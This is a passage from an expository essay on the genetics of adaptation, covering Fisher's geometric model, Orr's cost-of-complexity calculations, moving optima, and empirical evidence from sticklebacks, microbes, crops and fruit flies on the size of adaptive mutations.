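The fraction removed by a helpful mutation follows a beta distribution with parameters 1 and n/2, whose mean is 2/(n + 2). Because fixation favours mutations in proportion to their advantage, the fraction removed by a fixed mutation follows a beta distribution with parameters 2 and n/2, whose mean is 4/(n + 4). For large n, the mean effects are approximately

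- 2s₀/n for helpful mutations, and
- 4s₀/n for fixed mutations.

With 100 traits and a deficit of 0.1, the average helpful mutation has s = 0.002 and the average fixed mutation has s = 0.004. Each substitution removes about 4 per cent of the deficit, so it takes about 17 substitutions to halve it. With 200 traits, it takes about 35. The benefit of each substitution is smaller when there are more traits, which is one part of the cost of complexity.

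The most restrictive condition is the size of the mutations. Tenaillon states it as x ≫ 1, meaning that mutations are much larger than Fisher's standard size, and adds that helpful mutations must be extremely rare. But the values above require mutations that are large compared with z, which is a stronger condition because the standard size is much smaller than z when there are many traits. For mutations much larger than the standard size but much smaller than z, both means double, to 4s₀/n and 8s₀/n. For mutations well below the standard size, the gain depends on r as well as s₀, and the average fixed mutation has only about 1.6 times the effect of the average helpful one.

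Tenaillon also gives an exponential approximation for the fitness effects of both helpful and fixed mutations. It suits helpful mutations, whose most common effects are close to zero, but the distribution for fixed mutations approaches a gamma distribution that starts at zero, peaks at 2s₀/n and then declines. This peak is consistent with Orr's exponential distribution because it describes a single step from a known distance, whereas Orr's distribution sums over the steps of a walk.

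### When the optimum moves

Orr's walks begin after a sudden change in the environment, and the optimum then stays fixed. If the environment changes gradually, the population starts close to the optimum and has to follow it as it moves. Kopp and Hermisson first studied this process for a single trait with an optimum that moves at a constant speed. A mutation that shifts the trait by an amount a is harmful until the optimum has moved by a/2, because until then it would leave the trait farther from the optimum than before. If the optimum moves by 0.001 per generation, a mutation of size 0.2 becomes beneficial after 100 generations and one of size 2 only after 1,000. Small mutations become beneficial early, but their advantages are so slight that they take a long time to establish and spread. Mutations of intermediate size therefore tend to fix first.

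In their second paper, Kopp and Hermisson followed the population through many such steps. Over a long period, the distribution of fixed step sizes peaks at an intermediate value, as it does for a single step, because a steadily moving optimum keeps the population's distance from it from continually shrinking. The exponential distribution arises when the optimum is fixed, since the shrinking distance then leads to many tiny steps.

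The result depends on how fast the environment changes compared with the population's ability to respond. Kopp and Hermisson combine these factors in the ratio

γ = v/(kΘω³),

where v is the speed of the optimum, k the strength of selection, Θ the rate at which the whole population produces new mutations, and ω the standard deviation of mutation sizes. When γ is below about 0.1, the population follows the optimum closely and the environment sets the pace. Steps are small, and their average size, measured in units of ω, grows only with the fourth root of γ, so an optimum that moves 16 times as fast merely doubles it. When γ is above about 10, the population lags far behind and takes whatever large mutations arise.

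Sebastian Matuszewski, Joachim Hermisson and Michael Kopp extended the model to several traits in *Fisher's Geometric Model with a Moving Optimum*. They found that more complex organisms take larger steps towards the optimum. These organisms wait longer for a helpful mutation because more of their mutations have harmful side effects. The optimum moves further away while they wait, so larger mutations can help despite their side effects.

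A rough calculation gives the size of the effect when the optimum moves slowly. Suppose the population has fallen a distance δ behind. Helpful mutations are those that land within δ of the optimum, and their share of all mutations is proportional to δⁿ. Their advantage is proportional to δ², so the rate of substitution is proportional to δⁿ⁺². The time taken to fall this far behind is proportional to δ. A substitution therefore becomes likely when δⁿ⁺³ reaches a value set by γ, and the typical lag varies as γ^(1/(n+3)). Since γ is much less than 1 here, adding traits makes the lag larger. For the slow optimum in one of the two-trait simulations, including the numerical factors gives an average first step of about 0.3 times the standard deviation of mutational effects on a single trait. It would be about 0.18 times with one trait and about 0.7 times with five.

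The contrast with a stationary optimum depends partly on whether one holds constant the total size of mutations, as Orr does, or their typical effect on each trait, as Matuszewski and his colleagues do. Matuszewski's group simulated both conventions with both kinds of optimum. When the optimum moved slowly enough that environmental change limited the rate of adaptation, more complex organisms took larger steps towards it under either convention. When the optimum was stationary, the steps became smaller with more traits under Orr's convention but larger under the other. Under both conventions, the selection coefficients of fixed mutations fell with complexity when the optimum was stationary and rose when it moved.

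Complex organisms take larger steps because they have fallen farther behind the moving optimum. These steps don't make them better at keeping up, and in the simulations the average time to extinction fell as the number of traits rose. A mutation that follows the optimum in one trait usually disturbs others, and later substitutions repair the damage instead of making further progress. Some of these repairs even move the population backwards along the optimum's path. The increase in step size with complexity is therefore weaker over a whole walk than for the first step.

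It is difficult to tell from present-day organisms which kind of change they have experienced. Matuszewski and his colleagues discuss a cross between marine and freshwater sticklebacks in which the effects of the genetic differences had a humped distribution. The researchers who made the cross interpreted it as an exponential distribution missing many of the smallest effects, which are hard to detect. But a moving optimum would produce a hump even if they had detected every effect.

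## Evidence that adaptation uses mutations of large effect

Biologists had accepted micromutationism for decades when Orr and Jerry Coyne reviewed the evidence for it in *The Genetics of Adaptation: A Reassessment* (1992). They judged the genetic evidence to be mixed. Some adaptations apparently involved many genes of small effect, but others clearly involved major genes, each of which accounts for a large part of the difference between two forms. Most studies also had too little statistical power to detect a major gene, so their failure to find one was only weak evidence that none existed.

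Discover's *The genetics of adaptation, mutations of large effect?* lists some theoretical objections from the same review. If fitness has several peaks, a mutation that overshoots one may land near another. The side effects of a mutation may also matter much less for some traits than for others. These objections show only that large steps could be useful. Rockman (2012), in *The QTN Program and the Alleles That Matter for Evolution*, quotes Orr and Coyne's view that only data, not models, can determine the relative importance of major and minor genes.

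Orr notes that nearly all the textbook examples of adaptation in nature, such as dark moths in polluted areas and plants that tolerate heavy metals, involve a few genes of large effect, and often just one. Theorists since Fisher had usually assumed many genes of small effect. The infinitesimal model is the extreme case, with a practically infinite number of genes that each have a vanishingly small effect.

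Selective breeding gave an indirect reason to doubt the infinitesimal model. Under the model, a population takes about 1.4N generations to get halfway to its selection limit, or 28 generations if N is 20. Many laboratory lines of fruit flies and mice got there much sooner, as expected if some of the genes had large effects. Douglas Falconer, who noticed the discrepancy, warned against drawing firm conclusions from it.

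### Crosses between different forms

To find the genes behind a difference between two forms, geneticists cross them and then breed from the hybrids. Each of the resulting offspring inherits a different mixture of chromosome segments from the two forms. Markers, which are DNA differences at known positions, show which form each segment came from. For example, if plants with the maize version of a marker have fewer side branches on average than plants with the version from teosinte, maize's wild ancestor, at least one gene affecting branching probably lies near that marker. Geneticists call such a region a quantitative trait locus, or QTL. It can contain hundreds of genes.

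John Doebley and colleagues found that as few as five regions of the genome could account for the main differences between maize and teosinte, even though the two plants look very different. A further genetic test confirmed that the gene *teosinte branched-1* affects branching, and later work suggested that the relevant change lies in a small stretch of DNA that regulates the gene.

H. D. Bradshaw and colleagues crossed two species of monkeyflower, one pollinated mainly by bees and the other by hummingbirds. They measured 12 floral traits and used 66 genetic markers in about 500 plants. A few regions of the genome with large effects accounted for much of the difference between the species, and a fair number with small effects probably also contributed.

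Some biologists objected that farmers and pesticides impose harsher selection than nature does, so evidence from crops and pests might be misleading. This objection doesn't apply to monkeyflowers or to some of Orr's other cases. Wild fruit flies differ in their resistance to a parasitic wasp because of one or more genes on a single chromosome, and at least 60 per cent of the genome plays no part. Another fly species lives on a fruit that is toxic to its relatives. At least five chromosomal regions contribute to the adults' resistance, but large parts of the chromosomes have no detectable effect. Orr thinks geneticists have undervalued such negative results, because if thousands of genes of small effect scattered across the genome were responsible, every chromosome should contribute.

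Insecticide resistance provides the most extreme cases. The substitution of serine for alanine described earlier alters a channel in the insect's nerve cells, and resistance routinely involves the same change to a single DNA letter in every order of insects studied. Orr says this is as inconsistent with the infinitesimal view as is logically possible. Rockman cites mutations in another channel that raise flies' resistance to a different family of insecticides by up to 11,300 times. But a poison that attacks one protein is unusual because it suddenly puts the population far from its optimum and makes one trait matter far more than the others. Fisher's geometry favours large steps under these conditions, so insecticide resistance is a poor guide to adaptations that depend on many traits.

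The threespine stickleback is one of the best-studied natural cases. Marine sticklebacks colonised many new freshwater habitats at the end of the last ice age. According to *A recurrent regulatory change underlying altered expression and Wnt response*, marine fish typically have 32 or more bony plates along their sides, while freshwater fish have seven or fewer. Crosses traced this difference largely to one region of chromosome IV, which contains the gene *Eda*. *The importance of selection in the evolution of blindness in cavefish* describes experiments in which sticklebacks isolated in freshwater pools lost their armour within a few generations.

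It is less clear that the loss of armour was a single mutational step. *Fast Evolution from Precast Bricks* reports that the variants that suit sticklebacks to fresh water already exist at low frequencies in the sea, and that freshwater populations have repeatedly drawn on them. These populations therefore did not have to wait for new mutations, as populations do in Fisher's model. A region that affects several traits can contain one pleiotropic mutation, or several mutations so close together that fish nearly always inherit them as a block. Archambeault, Bärtschi and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptation via pleiotropy and linkage*, found a complex genetic architecture within the *Eda* region. A freshwater population may therefore acquire in one step a combination of mutations that originally built up over several.

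Major variants can have large effects on fitness as well as on appearance. The cavefish paper cites average selection coefficients of 0.11 in plants and 0.13 in animals for major advantageous variants. These averages come from variants already known to be important, so they don't describe advantageous mutations in general. *Ontogeny of escape response and body shape in threespine stickleback* notes that few studies have followed the fitness effects of mutations of large effect in wild populations across generations.

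### Bacteria and viruses

Experiments with microbes can rule out adaptation from old variants like those in sticklebacks. In *Dynamics of Adaptation and Diversification*, Lenski and Travisano (1995) founded each of 12 populations of *E. coli* from a single cell. Every day they moved 1 per cent of each culture into fresh medium, where the bacteria went through about 6.6 generations before the glucose ran out. They froze samples along the way and later measured fitness by competing the evolved bacteria against their ancestors.

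In one population, fitness was measured with ten assays every 100 generations for the first 2,000 generations. Average fitness rose in three apparent jumps, and a model with three steps fitted the data closely. All 12 populations adapted much faster at first than after several thousand generations.

The height of a jump in average fitness is better evidence of a large mutation than its suddenness, because any successful mutation is too rare to affect the average for most of its rise. A mutation that starts as one cell in five million takes about three times as long to reach 10 per cent of the population as it does to go from 10 to 90 per cent. Tenaillon reports jumps of up to 10 per cent in fitness, which are large. Lenski likewise describes the early pattern in individual populations as a series of sweeps by beneficial mutations of large effect.

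In Fisher's model, a mutation that raises fitness by 10 per cent (s = 0.1) cannot be tiny. For an organism at distance z = 1 from the optimum, the smallest such mutation has size 0.1 and points straight at the optimum. At z = 0.5, the smallest has size 0.26, about half the remaining distance. Mutations in other directions must be larger to give the same benefit.

However, the experiment favours large mutations. The populations contained millions of cells, and different cells often carried different helpful mutations at the same time. Since these bacteria reproduce asexually, they cannot combine their mutations, and the lineage with the largest advantage tends to displace the others. Mutations with much smaller benefits might also be hard to distinguish from measurement error.

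Christina Burch and Lin Chao tested the effect of population size directly in 1999, using Φ6, a virus that infects bacteria. Their founding virus came from a population that had accumulated harmful mutations in an earlier experiment, where researchers repeatedly restarted it from a single virus. Burch and Chao let copies of the founder evolve under seven treatments that differed in how many viruses were carried over at each transfer. *Experimental Evolution Studies in Φ6 Cystovirus* (Singhal, Balitactac and colleagues, 2024) lists these numbers as 10, 33, 100, 333, 1,000, 2,500 and 10,000.

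The smaller virus populations recovered by fixing a succession of mutations with small effects. The larger ones recovered faster because they fixed mutations with large effects. Burch and Chao had predicted this on the assumption that helpful mutations with small effects are much more common than those with large effects. If one virus in 1,000 carries a particular helpful mutation, a random sample of 10 viruses has only a 1 per cent chance of including it, while a sample of 10,000 will almost certainly include it. A small population therefore has to adapt through common mutations.

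Tenaillon treats the result as support for Fisher because small beneficial mutations outnumbered large ones. The result also counts against strict micromutationism, because the populations with access to large mutations adapted through them. Both readings seem right to me about the supply of mutations, but the founding virus was poorly adapted, so it had more to gain from a large step than a well-adapted virus would.

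### Why large effects are easier to find

Rockman accepts that mutations of large effect are real and important, but doubts that they are typical. He starts with a catalogue of 331 evolutionarily relevant mutations that David Stern and Virginie Orgogozo compiled in 2008. About a third come from domesticated organisms, including six mutations that disable the same gene in different breeds of cattle and cause abnormally heavy muscles. Another 11 per cent are insecticide-resistance mutations in just two genes. Most of the 331 came from studies of genes that researchers already suspected, or of traits that fall into a few distinct classes, and few came from QTL mapping.

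Geneticists tend to choose traits that differ dramatically and look likely to have a simple basis, and they publish when they find something. The wing shape of fruit flies is a less convenient trait. It responds readily to selection in the laboratory, and researchers have mapped dozens of QTLs for it, but when Rockman wrote, hundreds of person-years of work had not identified a single causal mutation. The best candidate explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in one population and none in another.

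Small studies also overestimate the effects they detect. Suppose a region changes a trait by 0.1 standard deviations, the standard error is also 0.1, and researchers report only effects at least three standard errors from zero. They will detect this region about 2 per cent of the time, and their estimate will then be at least three times the true effect. With five times as many plants, they would detect it about 22 per cent of the time and could report an estimate as low as 0.13. Orr knew of this bias but did not think it serious in his main examples, because the monkeyflower cross used about 500 plants and the fly studies used thousands of insects.

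Even with a larger sample, mapping studies can mistake many small effects for a few large ones. They usually test whether a region has an effect against the hypothesis that it has none, not against the hypothesis that small effects are spread across the genome. When researchers simulated traits with a very large number of tiny effects, the standard methods often reported a few large QTLs. Genes that happen to lie close together and act in the same direction look like one strong gene. Even if all the genes have identical effects, the estimates typically include a few large values and many small ones, which is easy to mistake for the exponential distribution that Orr predicted.

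Neighbouring genes that act in opposite directions cause the reverse error, because their effects cancel and the region appears to have no effect. This weakens Orr's argument from chromosomes with no detectable effect, although hiding the contribution of an entire chromosome would take a lot of cancellation. The problem doesn't affect the insecticide cases, where researchers identified the individual mutation.

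Lee, Gould and Stinchcombe (2014) argue in *Identifying the genes underlying quantitative traits* that searching for individual mutations can still give unique insight into how plants adapt, though they recommend that researchers refocus their efforts.

### Adaptation through many small shifts

A population can also adapt without fixing any mutation. In polygenic adaptation, variants at hundreds or thousands of places in the genome each become slightly more or less common, and the small changes add up. Weak selection can work this way because Mendelian inheritance preserves variation instead of blending it away, which gives selection time to act (Barton 2022).

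Variants already present in a population largely avoid the early losses that led Kimura to favour larger steps. In an asexual population with N = 10,000, a new mutation with a selective advantage of s = 0.01 is about ten times as likely to fix as one with s = 0.001. If each is already present in 5 per cent of the population, their chances of fixing are almost 100 per cent and 63 per cent, so the larger advantage makes fixation only 1.6 times as likely.

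Individual effects can be very small, as they are for human height. By 2009, surveys of up to about 90,000 people had linked 44 variants to height. The largest effect was about 0.06 standard deviations per copy, or roughly 4 millimetres, and together the variants explained much less than a tenth of the heritable variation. Rockman cites a later analysis of 3,925 people, which suggested that common variants too weak to detect individually could account for the rest. Small changes in the frequencies of many such variants can change a trait substantially. If 1,000 variants each add 0.01 standard deviations per copy, and each becomes five percentage points more common, average height rises by a full standard deviation.

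Height might be unusual, so it helps to look at traits that nobody chose for their genetics. Rachel Brem and Leonid Kruglyak measured the activity of 5,727 genes in 112 strains from a cross between two yeasts. Most of these traits were highly heritable, but they found no responsible region of the genome for more than 40 per cent of the highly heritable ones. For 45 per cent, a model with 30 equal effects fitted better than models with fewer.

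These results concern variation, and adaptation might use only part of it. In *The Oligogenic View of Adaptation*, Bell accepts that hundreds of genes of small effect may contribute to variation in a trait, but argues that the mutations that survive and spread are usually among the minority with large effects. Choosing between Bell's view and Rockman's therefore requires evidence from populations under selection.

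Some of that evidence comes from fruit flies. Henrique Teotónio and colleagues selected on genetically varied populations for more than 100 generations, then reversed the selection for 50. The flies' traits changed greatly in both phases, but variant frequencies shifted only modestly and overall genetic diversity stayed the same. *Genetic redundancy fuels polygenic adaptation in Drosophila* followed ten replicate populations for 60 generations and compared the results with simulations of 99 contributing variants. Some variants rose substantially in only a few of the populations, as expected if different combinations of variants can produce the same improvement.

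The variants that rose in only one to three populations were rare at the start and had the highest estimated selection coefficients. This may be partly because the researchers counted only variants that gained at least ten percentage points in frequency. Rising from 2 to 12 per cent takes nearly five times the selective advantage needed to rise from 40 to 50 per cent in the same time. Even experiments on polygenic adaptation can therefore miss the weakest effects.

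Sticklebacks are best known for one major armour gene, but they also appear to adapt through many smaller genetic changes. *Identification of Major and Minor QTL for Ecologically Important Morphological Traits* found 52 QTLs for body size, body shape and armour, some with large effects and many more with moderate to small ones. In *Genomic release-recapture experiment in the wild reveals within-generation polygenic selection*, researchers released hybrids of lake and stream sticklebacks and later recaptured the survivors. Changes in variant frequencies suggested that selection had acted on many parts of the genome within a single generation.

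The resistance mutations and the large early gains in *E. coli* contradict strict micromutationism. It is harder to establish how much of adaptation such mutations account for, because researchers would have to measure the small contributions too. *Genomic Signatures of Selection Are Enriched in Differentially Expressed Genes in Sticklebacks* describes linking adaptive variants of small effect to the traits they influence as a major remaining challenge.

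## How the rate of adaptation falls with the number of traits

In 2000 Orr turned from the size of adaptive steps to the speed of adaptation. His paper *Adaptation and the cost of complexity* calculates how fast a population's fitness rises on its way to the optimum, with the number of traits as one of the variables. Orr considered a genetically uniform population at distance z from the optimum, in which every mutation has the same size r and either fixes or disappears before the next one arises. The rate of adaptation is then the product of four quantities:

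- the number of new mutations per generation,
- the chance that a mutation helps,
- the chance that a helpful mutation fixes, and
- the average gain in fitness from a mutation that fixes.

The first is Nu, the population size times the mutation rate per individual. The other three depend on the geometry.

### Deriving the rate

As before, if y is the standard normal variable for a mutation's direction, the selection coefficient of a small step is

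s ≈ (zr/√n)(y − x).

When s is small, it is also the gain in log-fitness, so a gain of 0.01 means about 1 per cent more offspring. The mutation helps if y exceeds x, which happens with probability 1 − Φ(x). Averaged over the helpful mutations alone, y − x equals G(x)/[1 − Φ(x)], where G(x) is the expected gain from the discussion of Fisher's standard size. Since a helpful mutation fixes with probability 2s, the average chance of fixation is

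(2zr/√n) × G(x)/[1 − Φ(x)].

The last quantity needs more care, because the mutations that fix are not a random sample of the helpful ones. A mutation with twice the advantage is twice as likely to fix, so it must count twice in the average. The average gain from a fixed mutation is therefore

(zr/√n) × M(x)/G(x), where M(x) = (1 + x²)[1 − Φ(x)] − xφ(x).

M(x) is the expected value of (y − x)² with harmful mutations counted as zero. When the three quantities are multiplied together, G(x) and 1 − Φ(x) cancel, and the expected rise in log-fitness per mutation is

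(2r²z²/n) × M(x).

Multiplying by Nu gives the rise per generation. For any distribution of mutations, Tenaillon writes this rise as Nu times the average of 2s² over all mutations, again counting harmful ones as zero. The advantage s is squared because it both helps the mutation survive and is the amount the population gains.

### Three costs

As the number of traits increases, fewer mutations are beneficial, beneficial mutations are less likely to fix, and those that fix add less fitness. The values below are for an organism at z = 1 and mutations of size 0.1.

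| Traits (n) | Chance of helping | Chance of fixing if it helps | Average gain in log-fitness if it fixes | Expected gain per mutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.047 | 0.038 | 0.00077 |
| 100 | 0.31 | 0.013 | 0.011 | 0.000042 |
| 1,000 | 0.057 | 0.0027 | 0.0024 | 0.00000037 |

At these rates, raising fitness by 1 per cent takes about 13 mutations with 10 traits, 240 with 100 traits and 27,000 with 1,000 traits. Fisher had identified only the first of the three effects that slow adaptation. Between 10 and 100 traits, that effect slows adaptation by a factor of 1.4, the lower chance of fixation by 3.7 and the smaller gain by 3.5, which makes it 18 times slower overall.

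Orr put the second and third costs at about n^(−1/2) each, so each slows adaptation by a factor of about 3.2 when the number of traits increases tenfold. Both come from the r/√n in the formula for s. They persist when the first cost is negligible, although *Fisher's geometric model and the cost of complexity* describes them as consequences of it. For example, a mutation of size 0.001 has an almost even chance of being beneficial whether the organism has 10 traits or 100, but adaptation is still about ten times slower with 100.

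The rate falls most slowly, as 1/n, when mutations are small enough for x to stay close to zero and M(x) to stay close to ½. With larger mutations it falls faster, because x grows with √n and M(x) falls as x grows. In the table, the rate falls by a factor of 113 between 100 and 1,000 traits, whereas a 1/n decline would give a factor of 10. Orr therefore concluded that the rate declines *at least* as fast as 1/n. The same must be true of any fixed mixture of mutation sizes, since it is true of each size in the mixture.

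This conclusion depends on comparing organisms whose mutations have the same total size. If a mutation instead typically changes each trait by 0.01, however many traits there are, its total size is 0.01√n, which cancels the 1/n in the formula. Going from 10 traits to 100 then slows adaptation 2.2-fold, compared with the 10-fold that 1/n would imply. But going from 100 to 1,000 slows it about ten-million-fold, because the mutations are then so large that almost none help. Orr rejected this assumption because it makes very small mutations rare, whereas biologists usually expect them to be the most common.

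### The best mutation size

Perhaps complex organisms could avoid the cost by having smaller mutations. To find the size that gives the fastest adaptation, replace r with 2zx/√n in the formula for the rate, which becomes

(8z⁴/n²) × x²M(x).

The number of traits now appears only as a factor in front, so the best value of x is the same for every organism. It is x ≈ 0.925, where x²M(x) peaks. The value in the reading-group notes, about 0.95, is slightly too high, but the peak is so flat that the difference changes the speed by only about 0.1 per cent. The best size is larger than the size most likely to fix, x ≈ 0.61, because a larger mutation adds more fitness when it does fix.

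At the best mutation size, the expected gain per mutation is about 0.61z⁴/n². Ten times as many traits therefore make adaptation a hundred times slower, even when each organism has its best mutation size. For an organism at z = 1, the best size is 0.185 with 100 traits and 0.059 with 1,000. In both cases 18 per cent of mutations help, so tuning the size stops this share from falling as traits are added. But it further reduces the chance of fixation and the gain, because mutations are smaller by a factor of √n and the part of each that points towards the optimum is smaller by another factor of √n. The chance of fixation and the gain therefore each fall as 1/n. In a search that kept every improvement, the expected gain per mutation would fall only as 1/n.

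Between 10 and 100 traits, the rate of adaptation falls 100-fold when mutations are the best size for each organism, but only 18-fold when they are all of size r = 0.1. The falls differ because switching from 0.1 to the best size helps the simpler organism more. With 10 traits the best size is 0.585, so mutations of size 0.1 are much too small, and the switch makes adaptation roughly eight times faster. With 100 traits it makes adaptation only about 1.4 times faster.

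In principle, an experimenter could use the constant best value of x to measure complexity. Knowing the distance to the optimum and the mutation size that gives the fastest adaptation, they could solve x = r√n/(2z) for n. Orr suggested defining an effective number of dimensions in this way. According to the notes, this number is analogous to effective population size, but measuring it this way is more a thought experiment than a practical method.

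Tenaillon points out that no mutation size remains the best for long, because the best size shrinks as the population nears the optimum. With 100 traits, it falls from 0.185 at a distance of z = 1 to 0.046 at z = 0.25, so mutations well suited to the start of a walk are much too large towards the end.

### Fitness over time

Since z² = −2 ln w, the rate can be written in terms of fitness alone. If t counts the mutations that have arisen so far, Orr's result becomes

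dw/dt = −(4r²/n) × M(x) × w ln w.

The right-hand side is positive because ln w is negative. If the population starts far from the optimum, fitness follows an S-shaped curve. It rises slowly at first because the bell-shaped fitness function is nearly flat far from the optimum. Mutations there increase fitness by a large proportion, but from a very low level. With 100 traits and mutations of size 0.1, fitness rises fastest when it is about 0.28. The rise then slows because each movement towards the optimum raises fitness less, and fewer mutations produce such a movement.

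The second reason matters much more in complex organisms. With 100 traits, a population starting at z = 1 needs about 27,000 mutations to halve its distance to the optimum, raising its fitness from 0.61 to 0.88. Halving the distance again takes about 178,000 mutations and raises fitness only to 0.97. With 10 traits, the same two halvings take about 1,000 and 1,600 mutations. The more complex organism initially adapts at 1/18 of the simpler one's speed, then falls further behind because its mutations become too large sooner.

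If mutations were always the best size, the organism with 100 traits would adapt faster, but not much faster at the start. The first halving of its distance to the optimum would take about 25,000 mutations and the second about 99,000. Each further halving would take four times as many mutations as the one before, so unsuitable mutation sizes do not fully explain the slowdown near the optimum.

The equation describes an average over many populations. In a single population that adapts one mutation at a time, fitness rises in jumps, with long waits between them. Orr also assumed that harmful mutations never fix, so fitness in his model can only increase. This assumption is reasonable for a large population far from its optimum, but a small population stops short of the optimum, at a distance where the harm from drift balances the gains from selection.

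Populations of *E. coli* gain fitness quickly at first and then slowly, as the model predicts. This is weak support for Orr's equation in particular, because many models with diminishing gains produce a similar curve. Martin and Roques (2016), in *The non-stationary dynamics of fitness distributions*, knew of no model that had successfully predicted how fitness changes over time from independently measured parameters. They distinguish predicting a curve from fitting one to data, which several models can do equally well.

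### Competition between mutations

In Orr's formula, the rate of adaptation is proportional to the supply of mutations. A complex organism that adapted 18 times more slowly per mutation than a simple one could therefore keep up by producing 18 times as many mutations. This works only up to a point, because the derivation assumes that only one mutation spreads at a time.

In a population of 10 million cells, suppose one cell in a thousand acquires a mutation each generation. With 100 traits, z = 1 and r = 0.1, the formula predicts that log-fitness rises by 0.42 per generation, so the population would make up most of its deficit of 0.5 in a single generation. This is impossible, because a mutation with s = 0.01 takes about 3,000 generations to spread from one cell to the whole population, and many other helpful mutations arise in other cells in the meantime.

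In an asexual population, the lineages compete, as they did in the *E. coli* experiment, and most of the improvements disappear with the losing lineages. Biologists call this clonal interference. According to *Statistical Physics of Biological Evolution* (2012), it begins when a beneficial mutation takes longer to fix than the next one takes to appear. Martin and Roques add that harmful mutations accumulating in each lineage slow adaptation further.

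*The Speed of Adaptation in Large Asexual Populations* identifies two effects of this competition. Adaptation speeds up less with each further increase in population size, and the mutations that win have larger benefits. The paper's calculation, like other early ones, suggested that the speed approaches a finite limit in very large populations. Later work reviewed in *Statistical Physics of Biological Evolution* found that the speed keeps growing, but only in proportion to the logarithm of population size. Going from a million cells to 10 million then makes adaptation about 17 per cent faster, not ten times faster. Under these conditions, a larger population could hardly compensate for a complex organism's slow adaptation.

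On the other hand, competition should reduce the first of Orr's three costs. A population that already has more helpful mutations than it can use loses little if fewer mutations are helpful. The smaller benefit of each mutation still slows adaptation, so it isn't obvious from these general results how steeply the speed should fall with the number of traits.

Simulations of Fisher's model suggest that the cost of complexity persists under heavy competition. Gordo and Campos (2013), in *Evolution of clonal populations approaching a fitness peak*, simulated asexual populations of up to 10 million individuals, with mutation rates realistic for bacteria. Populations with more traits still adapted more slowly, and fitness rose quickly before reaching a plateau. In their model, however, each mutation changes every trait independently, with a given variance per trait. Adding traits therefore also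 makes mutations larger unless the variance is reduced, so the slowdown is not directly comparable with Orr's.

*Competition and fixation of cohorts of adaptive mutations under Fisher geometrical model* includes a comparison that avoids this problem. Each mutation changed three randomly chosen traits, with the same typical effect on each, so its size did not depend on how many traits the organism had. The populations had 10,000 individuals, produced about ten mutations per generation and started with a fitness of 0.5. Those with fewer traits reached a higher fitness within the simulated period of tens of thousands of generations. Keeping mutation size independent of the number of traits makes this comparison closer to Orr's, but his mutations affect every trait. Both sets of simulations support his result that adaptation is slower with more traits, but neither tests the 1/n relationship.

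Mutations in these simulations often fixed in groups instead of one by one. Groups were larger when mutations had weaker effects or arose more often, and the number of traits had very little effect on group size in the first fixation. As populations approached the optimum, the groups shrank and fixation of single mutations became more common. The assumption that mutations fix one at a time may therefore describe the late stages of adaptation better than the early ones, although simulated populations with weak mutations took a long time to reach that stage.

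The model with a fixed optimum is less able to explain why one *E. coli* population kept accumulating mutations at an almost constant rate over 20,000 generations while its gains in fitness slowed greatly. In the simulations by Gordo and Campos with a fixed optimum, mutations generally stopped accumulating once fitness reached its plateau. When they let the optimum shift by a tiny random amount every generation, fitness still levelled off, but mutations kept fixing at a constant rate.

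### Sex and existing variation

Recombination can reduce competition between helpful mutations by bringing them together from different individuals into one descendant. Orr's derivation doesn't involve recombination, even though Orr had a sexual organism in mind, because with only one mutation present there is nothing to combine. Martin and Roques say that models like Orr's also apply to sexual populations in which many mutations spread at once, provided that the mutations are inherited independently and don't change each other's effects on fitness. Fisher's model meets the second condition only approximately, since two mutations that are each helpful alone can overshoot the optimum together.

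How much recombination speeds up adaptation depends on the model. *Rate of adaptation in sexuals and asexuals* (2013) analyses a genome without epistasis, in which each of two sites can improve without limit. In this model, the advantage of sexual populations grows with population size, but they never adapt more than about twice as fast as asexual ones.

*Survival of the simplest* (Held, Klemmer and Lässig, 2018) finds a larger role for recombination in a different cost of complexity. Its model of microbial evolution measures complexity by the number of genes and the cost by the fitness lost to mutations. Competition between lineages makes this loss grow faster than linearly with the number of genes, so selection favours smaller genomes. Recombination can make the growth linear again. This result doesn't confirm Orr's, because an organism could have many genes but few independent traits under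 selection, but it gives a separate reason to expect a cost of complexity in asexual microbes.

Orr also left out standing variation, the variants already present when the environment changes, such as those that suit sticklebacks to fresh water. Martin and Roques think this variation may be critical to short-term adaptation, and note that there is little theory or data on its effects in asexual organisms. The formula is most informative about long walks, in which a population uses up its initial variation and then relies on new mutations.

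### What the comparison holds equal

Orr showed that a complex organism adapts more slowly than a simple one at the same distance from its optimum, given the same supply of mutations of the same size. The rate of adaptation is still positive for any number of traits, as long as the population is away from its optimum and its mutations are not too large to help.

Real organisms differ in all of these respects, so the formula can't be used to predict how fast mice adapt relative to bacteria from their numbers of traits alone. A complex species could even gain fitness faster than a simpler one if it starts farther from its optimum. With 100 traits, mutations of size 0.1 raise log-fitness by about 0.00026 each at z = 2, which is six times as much as at z = 1 but still less than the 0.00077 for an organism with 10 traits at z = 1.

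The cost of complexity also refers only to slower adaptation, not to the energy or materials needed to build a more complex body. Orr allowed that complexity may have ecological advantages that more than make up for the slower adaptation. For example, an animal with eyes has more traits to get right, but it can find food that an animal without eyes cannot.

Every organism in the model has the same maximum fitness of 1, so complexity cannot raise the fitness an organism can reach. According to the reading-group notes, comparisons between different numbers of traits may not mean much if an additional trait also changes the fitness available at the optimum. *The emergence of complexity and restricted pleiotropy in adapting networks* suggests that greater complexity may raise the maximum. A complex organism could then adapt more slowly than a simple one and still end up fitter. If the two start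 equally fit and the complex one has the higher maximum, how long the simple one stays ahead depends on the difference between their maximum fitnesses as well as on n.

Orr's formula also doesn't describe how complexity itself evolves, because it holds n fixed. The notes suggest that, all else being equal, a mutation that removed a trait without harming function should be able to spread. But a new mutation spreads because its carriers are fitter now, and a simplification that only made later adaptation faster would give them no immediate advantage. In an asexual population, it could still benefit indirectly by staying linked to the helpful mutations that its carriers' descendants acquired sooner.

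## Traits that matter unequally and other shapes of fitness

Orr's calculation treats all traits as equally important. In a real animal, fitness may depend heavily on tooth shape and hardly at all on fur shade, and mutations may change some traits much more than others. If a few traits account for most of the effect of mutations on fitness, an organism with 100 traits might adapt almost as fast as one with ten.

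### From spheres to ellipsoids

Take again the animal for which only body size and coat thickness matter, and suppose that selection on the coat is a ninth as strong as selection on size. A coat that is off by 3 units then costs as much fitness as a size that is off by 1. The line joining equally fit animals is an ellipse, three times as long in the direction of coat thickness as in the direction of size. With more traits it becomes an ellipsoid, and fitness is

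w = exp(−½(a₁z₁² + a₂z₂² + … + aₙzₙ²)),

where zᵢ is the displacement of trait i from its best value and aᵢ is the strength of selection on that trait. Setting every aᵢ to 1 restores Fisher's spheres.

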